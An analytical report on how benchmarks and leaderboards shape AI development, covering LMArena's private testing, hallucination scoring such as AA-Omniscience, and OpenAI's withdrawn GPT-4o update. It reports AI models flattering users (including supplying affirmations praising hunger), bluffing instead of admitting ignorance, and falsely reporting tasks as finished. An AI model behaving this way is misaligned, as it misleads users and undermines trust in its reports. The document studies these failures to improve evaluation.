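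In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million LMArena contests and 243 models. They found that Meta privately tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4. LMArena published scores only for models that companies made public, so a company could enter many versions and release only the one with the best score.

A company gains more from this when the versions' scores differ more. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the best of 20 versions will on average score about $1.9s$ above the mean, and the best of 50 about $2.2s$. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions added 100 points, which implies that $s$ was about 54.

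LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this spread was arbitrary and unrelated to real votes. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a win rate from 50 to 51.6 per cent. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the simulation used identical submissions, whose scores differ only by chance. New votes after release gradually remove this small gain.

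LMArena is probably right about luck, but companies have little reason to test 27 identical copies. If the versions really differ, the best one keeps its lead however many people vote. LMArena accepts this and sees it as a benefit, because the leaderboard helps companies find their best models. But "best" means the version that LMArena's voters prefer when they compare two answers. If a company picks its release on that basis, the leaderboard has influenced the product, even if every score is accurate. The programmer Simon Willison similarly complained that LMArena's first response to the paper ignored the incentive to enter dozens of models and publish only the winner.

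The leaderboard also supplies training material, since companies can see what people asked their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. When they trained models on mixtures with different amounts of this data, raising its share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. This shows that training on LMArena's requests helps a great deal on similar ones. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself.

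Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and had complained that they appeared too rarely. LMArena depends on the companies it ranks.

Meta's Llama 4 entry on the LMArena leaderboard is the clearest documented case of special training for a leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the downloadable version. The leaderboard influenced a model that Meta trained, but not the one it released to the public.

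In response to the paper by Singh and colleagues, LMArena planned to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its score would stay "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. These changes address luck and secrecy, but companies can still release whichever version voters like best. Singh and colleagues had wanted to limit this by capping private tests and publishing every result.

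LMArena has since become a large business. By June 2026 its paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026), and in October the company raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion (凤凰网, *短短10个月几乎翻倍*, 2026). The service gives developers a detailed analysis of their models' performance based on users' feedback, so they can now learn which weaknesses lose them votes as well as where they rank. LMArena has also added a ranking for behaviour that a simple vote can miss, such as taking actions nobody asked for or falsely reporting that a task is finished. If leaderboards steer development, this ranking should make models less likely to report unfinished work as finished.

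### The scores in a release announcement

Much less is known about how the table of scores at release affects training. Meta's case shows that at least one company prepared a special model for a public ranking. Sutskever goes further, saying that developers think about the table months in advance, when they choose training environments. This is plausible, because they could do little to change the scores in the week before a release. But outsiders see only the finished table, and a company that trained for coding because of its customers would publish the same high coding scores as one that trained for the table.

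### Whether developers follow benchmarks or customers

Developers may simply train for what customers want, while benchmark designers write tests for the same abilities. Much of the spending on training environments fits this view. Companies use Slack and Salesforce every day, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Wanting to do well on computer-use benchmarks hardly explains paying that much for a copy of one product. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, can build training tasks from its own users' data.

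Demand sometimes also shapes the benchmark. For its GDPval test, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from large sectors of the economy and had experienced professionals write more than a thousand tasks. Kourabi and Patel see GDPval as part of a shift from tests of abstract ability to tests of usefulness. But once such a test exists, its score can also become a target, so influence may run in both directions at different times.

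Anthropic's concentration on coding fits either view, because SWE-bench provided a prominent score to improve and programmers were a large market. Kourabi and Patel describe the company as an aggressive buyer of environments, often a new supplier's first customer. They say its efforts centre on coding, with computer use and biology growing. The Claude component shows that Anthropic's models have a distinctive profile, but the company's motive can't be inferred from it.

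The ease of grading could also explain why benchmarks and training cover the same abilities. A founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". RL and benchmarks both need a reliable grader, so both will favour coding over comforting a bereaved customer, even if neither influences the other. RL also needs tasks that the model sometimes gets right, ideally at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, because it works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. An ability that a model lacks completely may therefore go untrained for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. But if grading is the obstacle, a benchmark designer who invents a good grader also makes it possible for developers to train the ability, whether or not they care about the benchmark score.

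The most informative cases are those where customer demand and benchmarks favour different abilities. Few customers need a model to solve coloured-grid puzzles, yet ARC-AGI material evidently got into Gemini's training data, and four major developers reported ARC-AGI scores. This is some evidence that benchmarks steer training even without demand, although Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether the training was deliberate. The opposite case would be an ability that customers pay for but no public benchmark measures. If models improved at it as fast as at measured abilities with similar demand, benchmarks would matter less than Karpathy and Sutskever believe.

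Timing could also help show whether benchmarks or customers drive progress on an ability. If benchmarks do, progress should speed up after a test for the ability becomes popular and slow down after developers stop reporting the score. If customers do, progress should follow changes in what people use the models for. But designers often write a benchmark just as an ability becomes interesting, so the test's popularity and customers' use of the ability can change together.

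An experiment would avoid this problem. Benchmark designers could write tests for, say, 20 pairs of abilities, with similar demand and difficulty within each pair. They would toss a coin to decide which test in each pair to publish and keep the other secret. A year later they would test new models on fresh questions for all 40 abilities and calculate, for each pair,

$$\text{effect of publishing} = \text{gain on the published ability} - \text{gain on the secret ability}$$

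If customers determine what developers train, the average difference should be close to zero. The two abilities in a pair would have to be quite unrelated, because transfer between them would hide the effect. The fresh questions should also come in a new format, to separate real improvement from practice at one kind of test. The main drawback would be that the designers would have to leave half their work unpublished for a year.

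If benchmarks do steer developers, the effect need not be bad. Singh and colleagues criticise LMArena but credit leaderboards with driving progress in computer science, because a shared test lets researchers see which of their ideas work. They argue that benchmarks influence research directions and funding, so an unrepresentative one may draw effort towards less useful problems. This is an argument for aiming at more tests, and the Apple experiment gives it some support. Adding targets made little difference up to five benchmarks, but beyond that, performance on tests outside the target set improved steadily. Aiming at the 39 less common benchmarks instead of the ten common ones lowered performance on the ten by 1.5 points and raised it on the 39 by 2.2.

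## Two behaviours that went unscored: admitting ignorance and avoiding flattery

Nobody has yet published half of a set of paired tests and kept the other half secret for a year. The nearest evidence comes from behaviours that long went unscored and then got a score. Until recently, most benchmarks gave a model no credit for admitting that it didn't know an answer. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that scores an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer, so later models offer some evidence of whether such a score helps. The other behaviour is flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for it in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so eager to please that the company withdrew the update within days.

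### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues explain such errors in two stages. Pre-training makes some of them almost unavoidable, because a birthday can't be worked out from a person's name. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but they argue that it often doesn't, because developers tune their models to do well on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

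Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can expect to earn

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

by answering. This is better than 0 only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of success is worth making. With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with $\lambda = 3$ only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

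Imagine a model that knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses, it will get about 10 of those right and 30 wrong:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Score with guessing | Score without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring ($\lambda = 0$), a model that answers "I don't know" when unsure therefore ranks below a model with the same knowledge that guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with made-up details. Most of the questions that Bench-2-CoP counted as tests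 of hallucination also reward guessing, because they come from MMLU.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmark designers to choose a confidence threshold $t$, instruct the model to answer only above it, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$, so that answering improves the expected score only above the threshold. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake). Stating the threshold makes the test fairer, because otherwise the instructions leave unclear whether the model should give its best guess or answer only when nearly certain.

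They also want the change made to the main benchmarks, and doubt that a few additional hallucination tests would be enough. A model that stops guessing loses points on almost every other test. One small test can stop a model from opening every reply with "Certainly" because dropping that word doesn't lower its other scores.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which behaviour gets the best score. The paper contains no experiment in which a developer changed the scoring and the model stopped guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which could reward abstention in its own training regardless of how public leaderboards score it.

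### How AA-Omniscience scores an "I don't know"

Artificial Analysis then launched the kind of additional test that Kalai and colleagues doubted would be enough. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of a type of coal. The models have no search tool. Artificial Analysis tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A separate model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

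If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the main score is

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

This is the earlier rule with $\lambda = 1$, so a model should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. The instructions don't mention that number, so they fall short of what Kalai and colleagues proposed.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

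$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out questions the model got right. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 5 partially right, and abstains on 25, its hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40 per cent, although it got only a fifth of the questions wrong.

The hallucination rate needs to be read together with the number of right answers, because a model can have a high rate even when it is right to answer. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of each answer and is right 60 per cent of the time. Under this index it should answer everything. On 100 questions it would get 60 right and 40 wrong, which earns 20 points, against 0 for abstaining throughout, but its hallucination rate would be 100 per cent because it never abstained. A low rate doesn't necessarily show that a model is good, either. On an earlier version of the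 results page, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1 per cent. Jackson and colleagues note that a model which refused every question would have come fourth of the 36 they tested, since only three scored above zero.

### How the rates have changed

Leading models now differ widely on this measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives hallucination rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives late-October rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

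The earlier figures in this table come from Jackson and colleagues, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, and from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026):

| Developer | Model | Results published | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | November 2025 | High | 81 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | Maximum | 92 |
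| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Maximum | 51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Maximum | 59 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | Not stated | 48 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | Maximum | 50 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | Not stated | Over 78 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | High | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | High | 11 |

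Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the company removed saturated questions from the test in October 2026, which lowered most models' index scores. The hallucination rate should have changed less, because removing questions that nearly every model got right takes out few wrong answers or abstentions. Still, the rise from 51 to 59 per cent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra spans the revision, so some of it may be due to the revision. Reasoning effort can also affect the rate, which for Gemini 4 Carbon was 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort.

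Google's record looks most like a fix, since its rate fell from over 78 per cent to 4 per cent in less than a year. Elon Musk's xAI also improved, from 64 per cent for Grok 4 to 17 per cent for Grok 4.20, which Artificial Analysis once listed as the lowest rate of any model.

OpenAI's record fits the idea less well. GPT-5.1 came out a week before the test and scored above zero on the index, which means it gave more right answers than wrong ones. Since no model got more than 39 per cent right, its hallucination rate can't have been above about 64 per cent. That was already well below GPT-5's rate, and the new test can't have caused the drop. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate then reached 92 per cent, when the test had been public for months. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell to 51 per cent without a loss of accuracy, which rose by 4 points.

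Anthropic's hallucination rate has hardly moved. Its models had the three lowest rates when the test appeared, so the company may have seen less reason to work on them. But users can get far fewer wrong answers even when the rate stays flat. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36 per cent of the questions right and had an index score of 4.8, so it got about 31 per cent wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, gets 79 per cent right with an index score of 67, so it gets only about 12 per cent wrong, on a harder set of questions. By the same arithmetic, its hallucination rate is still about 57 per cent. It gives fewer wrong answers because it can answer more questions correctly, but it is apparently no more likely to admit ignorance when it can't.

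Developers now have a commercial reason to care about the rate. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Carbon's launch, lists the rise from 4 to 11 per cent among the new model's weaknesses. OpenAI publishes its own rate. Fortune (2026) found that the company changed the figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2 to 2 per cent on launch day, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. These figures are so far below 51 and 92 per cent that OpenAI must be measuring something else, perhaps the share of all answers that contain a falsehood. Both measures still show a large improvement.

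Including AA-Omniscience in a prominent ranking is also a step towards what Kalai and colleagues wanted, which was for the main scores to stop rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis has made a similar change to its version of a legal work test from the company Harvey. Work that meets every other requirement now gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### Whether the guessing was neglect

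Models may guess because admitting ignorance is too hard to teach, rather than because their developers haven't tried, but technical difficulty can't explain the large gap in hallucination rates between two models of about the same general strength. In September, Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent against Astra's 51. That comparison is more persuasive than the evidence cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which is mixed. *SHS* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input, but also evidence that larger models have a usable sense of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

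Abstaining could also make a model less helpful. A model that abstains whenever it has any doubt will withhold many right answers, and some users would rather have a guess. Somebody who wants ideas to look up later loses little from a wrong one, so their $\lambda$ is close to 0, whereas a pharmacist checking a dose might set it at 9 or higher. The trade-off is real, but nobody seems to have had to accept a rate of 80 or 90 per cent because of it. When Carbon came out, it had the best AA-Omniscience result of any model, with a rate of 11 per cent.

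Users may also like confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers for training often prefer fluent, confident ones to hedged ones, and that a reward model trained on their ratings favours the same kind of answer. A developer could therefore produce a model that bluffs without looking at a leaderboard. This preference explains less about behaviour on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions ask the model to abstain if it isn't confident. A user who writes such an instruction presumably doesn't want a bluff, though a model trained to bluff may well do so anyway.

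Models may also learn to guess through reinforcement learning. An environment that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing just as a benchmark does. If a developer's environments work like this, its models will learn to guess even if the developer doesn't care about benchmark scores. Better benchmarks will change little until the developer also changes the rewards.

The high rates of 2025 therefore look largely avoidable, and Google's older models were probably a case of neglect. It is much less certain that the lack of a benchmark caused the neglect. OpenAI's researchers had published their analysis two months before AA-Omniscience appeared, customers had complained about made-up facts for years, and no comparable behaviour went unscored over the same period to serve as a control. The new score probably sped up work that some developers already had reason to do.

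### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. As well as complimenting users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

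The following week, OpenAI said in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They were intended, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

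Changes that pass separately can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 2 points lower than a frank one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 3 points higher. If one change moves a quarter of the total weight from the main signal to the user ratings, the frank answer still scores higher, by $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$ points. If a second change moves another quarter, the flattering answer scores higher by $0.5 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0.5$ points, and training starts to reinforce flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

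In OpenAI's usual checks before the release, the automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone and style, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it did not require new versions to be tested for any of these problems before release. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results from the automated and A/B tests, and released the update.

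The A/B test was badly suited to finding the problem. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training rewards. A model that had learned to win immediate approval would do well on those ratings. LMArena's public votes have the same weakness, since voters don't have to keep using the model they prefer.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

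OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to allow behavioural problems, including hallucination and deception, to block a release even when the A/B results looked good. Until then it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try new versions early, and to reward long-term satisfaction more heavily than immediate reactions.

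Showing that the repair lasted would require running the same sycophancy test on the withdrawn version and each later model. OpenAI's two accounts describe a new safeguard but include no sycophancy score for any version, so they give no baseline for judging later models. Artificial Analysis has since introduced AA-PersonalityBench, which rates 30 personality traits in models' answers. A public test like this makes it easier for outsiders to notice a sudden change in a model's manner, but the best score is harder to determine because no single level of warmth or agreement suits everyone.

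### How far this was a failure of measurement

Technical difficulty cannot explain the sycophancy, because OpenAI already had a less sycophantic model and needed only a day to restore it. Users' preferences explain more. People gave higher ratings to agreeable answers, and a company that trains on those ratings will get more agreeable answers. But users also objected strongly within days, so their ratings of single answers were a poor guide to what they wanted from the product. OpenAI also mentions that a model that tries to be supportive can easily become insincere, though the previous version had balanced support and sincerity better.

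Lack of effort only partly explains the episode. OpenAI had kept sycophancy at a tolerable level without a release test, and its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it. But it had no way to notice when other changes undid that work. This is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimising hard for a few measured quantities lowers one that nobody measured.

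It also shows customers quickly detecting a problem, as a benchmark is meant to do. They noticed because the flattery was blatant and appeared overnight in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. If the same change had happened gradually over a year of small updates, users would have had no earlier version fresh in their minds to compare it with. Also, few people complain that a chatbot agrees with them too much.

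### From propensities to capabilities

Admitting ignorance and avoiding flattery are both propensities, so they probably make the effects of a missing test look easier to fix than they would be for a capability. A model that already has some sense of its own uncertainty only has to learn to act on it, and OpenAI could remove the flattery by going back to an older version. If a model can't translate into Somali because no developer has ever trained it to, someone would first have to collect the data or build the training environments. The small models in Yang and colleagues' experiments hardly improved at puzzles until they practised puzzles.

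The two cases may also overstate the harm of a missing test. Ordinary training discouraged both behaviours, because right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses and users' ratings reward flattery. Other capabilities seldom face this pressure; training rarely rewards a model for translating badly, for example. An untested capability will more often stay the same or decline slowly while the developer works on something else.

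Admitting ignorance also requires a capability that a scoring rule can't supply. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right, and each abstains on 40. The first can identify its unreliable answers and abstains on exactly those, so it gets 60 right and none wrong, for an index score of 60. The second abstains at random, so on average it gets 36 right and 24 wrong and scores 12. The models abstain equally often, and their scores differ only because the first can tell which questions to skip. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing for this ability by giving a model the same questions with different stated thresholds and checking whether its errors fall as the threshold rises. If they don't, the developer would have to improve the model's judgement of its own answers, because rewarding it for abstaining more often would not be enough.

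The weakness in OpenAI's release process would apply to capabilities in much the same way. Its testers sensed a problem before the release but had no measurement to weigh against the scores that looked good. A tester who suspects that a new model has become worse at explaining official letters, or at remembering a client's case, is in the same position if the company doesn't test that ability.

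## Choosing what to measure with a limited budget

Evaluators cannot test everything they might want to, because expert-written tasks are expensive and each new model has to be tested again. Some of their published criteria for choosing what to test make them less likely to test neglected abilities.

### How evaluators choose now

For its general index, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". It also considers whether it can keep a benchmark running, and it accepts only benchmarks scored between 0 and 1, which rules out ratings based on votes. These criteria suit an index that compares many models, because a benchmark that few developers run adds little to it. But if every developer neglects an ability, any test of it is unlikely to be widely used.

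ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* caps the cost of a run at $10,000 and uses a single run instead of an average. A commercial service qualifies for the verified leaderboard only if it brings in more than $10 million a month. The foundation expects commercial pressure to push companies of that size to build models that generalise, which should discourage them from tuning a model to one test. This safeguard is incomplete, because Google easily meets the condition and ARC material still evidently got into Gemini's training data.

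Regulators start from possible harms. Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The code also lists 14 capabilities for developers to consider as possible sources of risk, but it doesn't require a separate test for each. Prandi and colleagues used this list to sort benchmark questions. The code does require some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which may catch problems nobody has listed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code might indicate what other countries will come to expect.

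### What tests cost

Running a test can be expensive even after someone else has built it. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tested nine models on nine benchmarks of work with software tools. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, this took 21,730 attempts and cost about $40,000, or just under $2 an attempt. The most expensive run of a benchmark cost roughly 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Princeton's team has since paused adding new models.

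*The Price of Progress* reports that the price of running benchmarks has stayed flat or risen, even though the price of reaching a given score on GPQA-Diamond has fallen considerably. Presumably evaluators spend the savings on stronger models that do more reasoning.

Building a test usually costs more. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* mentions spending millions of dollars on benchmarks that may approach saturation within a year or two. A smaller test of 200 tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000 at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted for training environments.

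### A rule for setting priorities

An evaluator could rank possible tests with a simple rule, given here as an illustration and not as an established method:

$$\text{priority} = \frac{\text{importance} \times (1 - p)}{\text{cost}}$$

Importance runs from 1 to 5, and cost is relative to that of a cheap test. The predictability $p$ is the share of the variance in models' scores on the new test that their existing scores already predict. With invented numbers, the rule ranks three possible tests as follows:

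| Possible test | Importance | Predictability $p$ | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another contest-maths test | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tax work | 5 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| A little-tested dialect | 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.4 |

The tax test ranks above the maths test even though it costs three times as much, because existing scores predict much less of its result. The dialect test ranks first, although it matters to fewer people. Small errors in $p$ matter most when $p$ is high. Lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.8 would double the priority of the maths test, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the priority of the dialect test by only an eighth.

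The rule gives silly priorities if an evaluator applies it mechanically. A test that graded models by tossing coins would have a $p$ of 0, because nothing predicts a coin toss, and would look very informative. The evaluator should ignore variance that is only noise. A trivial test can also rank high because it is cheap. A generated puzzle with an importance of 1, a $p$ of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 would have a priority of 5, about twice the dialect's, so it makes sense to set a minimum importance first.

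### Predicting scores on a test that doesn't exist yet

The value of $p$ for tax, 0.4, is a guess, and the scores in Surge AI's *Benchmarks* show how far off such a guess can be. The company's tax test has 50 assignments, and an attempt passes if it meets 95 per cent of the grading criteria. All 16 models with a tax score also have a score on the company's finance test, and a linear fit on the finance scores explains about 80 per cent of the variance in the tax scores. Tax still looks like a separate ability if only the top scores are compared, because the best model passed the tax test 10.8 per cent of the time, while the best score on the company's research-mathematics test was 83.2 per cent. If $p$ is 0.8, the priority of the tax test falls from 1.0 to 0.33, below that of the maths test.

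Among the nine models that did best on both tests, the finance scores account for only about 53 per cent of the variance in the tax scores, which would put the priority at 0.78. The priority therefore depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare, and nobody could have calculated it before the tax test existed. The two tests also probably agree more than unrelated tests would, because they come from the same company and have a similar design.

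A high $p$ means that existing scores predict which models will do better, but not how well any of them will do. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 42.5 per cent in finance and 9.2 per cent in tax. An accountant deciding whether to use a model needs the tax score, but the rule does not count providing it as part of the tax test's value.

A low $p$ can also be misleading, since tests may disagree only because models have had unequal practice for them. Wang and Heckel found this with two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. An evaluator who looked only at the ordinary scores might have concluded that the two tests measured different abilities.

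Scores on some tests can stop predicting the score on another once developers respond to an evaluator's choices. In the earlier example of ten unrelated skills, the average of nine scores predicts about 78 per cent of the variance in the tenth because developers with more money spend more on every skill. An evaluator might reasonably drop the tenth test. If developers then stopped working on that skill, the prediction would fail, and the evaluator would have no test to detect the failure.

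A prediction based on transfer is safer, because the skill would keep improving as a side effect of other work. *Bento* uses evidence of transfer to shorten benchmarks. It identifies pairs of tasks where learning one helps a model with the other, and treats those tasks as overlapping.

The EU's code relies on a similar prediction. A developer may skip independent outside evaluation of a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no differences that would materially increase the risk. Skipping the evaluation saves a lot of work, since the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The second condition should catch a model that its developer has deliberately trained in hacking. If a model became better at hacking as an unnoticed side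 effect of other training, only the lightweight benchmarks could catch it.

### Sampling tasks from real work

Evaluators can avoid some guesswork by taking tasks from jobs people already do. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They used a language model to match each task to the jobs and skills it involved, and the results agreed with those of human checkers about 90 per cent of the time.

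The published coverage percentages correspond to these counts:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Job families covered, out of 23 | Skills covered, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 | 7 |
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 13 | 35 |

GDPval's 220 tasks come from 44 occupations and cover far more kinds of work than SWE-bench's 2,294. A small test can therefore have wide coverage if its designers choose tasks from a list instead of collecting whatever is easy to find. But a whole job family counts as covered if even one task matches it, so the number of covered families overstates coverage.

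The distribution of tasks shows larger gaps. Most tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 per cent of American workers. People do 88 per cent of management tasks and 70 per cent of legal tasks digitally, but those fields supplied only 1.4 and 0.3 per cent of the benchmark examples. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to designers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, but the benchmarks largely omit this, which agrees with what ADeLe and Competency Gaps found.

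Scores on real work are also easy to interpret, even for a client who knows nothing about benchmarks. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. But one can't tell from the rise how much developers trained for this kind of project. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are level on Epoch AI's general index, and both scored about 21 per cent in Anthropic's comparison, which is a small sign that general scores predict scores on the Remote Labor Index.

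Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* proposes testing whether an AI system can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest, and concedes that such tests would be "messier". Their main weakness is the cost of human judgement, but they might still be worthwhile because writing and law are hard to grade automatically.

Designers can save money by testing models on fewer tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) started from 287 computer-based occupations and created a few tasks to represent the skills they share. This assumes that a model with a skill in one job also has it in another. That may not hold, since practice in one social task didn't improve average performance on the others in the negotiation experiments.

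A list of paid occupations also omits much of what people use AI for, such as understanding a diagnosis or preparing for a difficult conversation. It leaves out abilities that nobody would hire for, such as evading human oversight. Even within paid work, economic value is only one possible criterion for choosing tasks. *JobBench* (2026) instead chooses tasks that experts most want to hand over to an AI system. This criterion is closer to what users want, but experts may not think to delegate a task if they have never seen a model do it.

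### Keeping tests secret or replacing them

Keeping a test secret prevents models from memorising the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its tasks and keeps two other sets private. It tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, sending the tasks to the companies' servers under agreements that they won't keep the data. Only a few trusted parties can see the fully private set.

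Some leakage is still possible, so the foundation releases a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores. Developers can practise on the public tasks, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. This is a rough signal, because the gap also disappears when a model scores close to 100 per cent on both sets.

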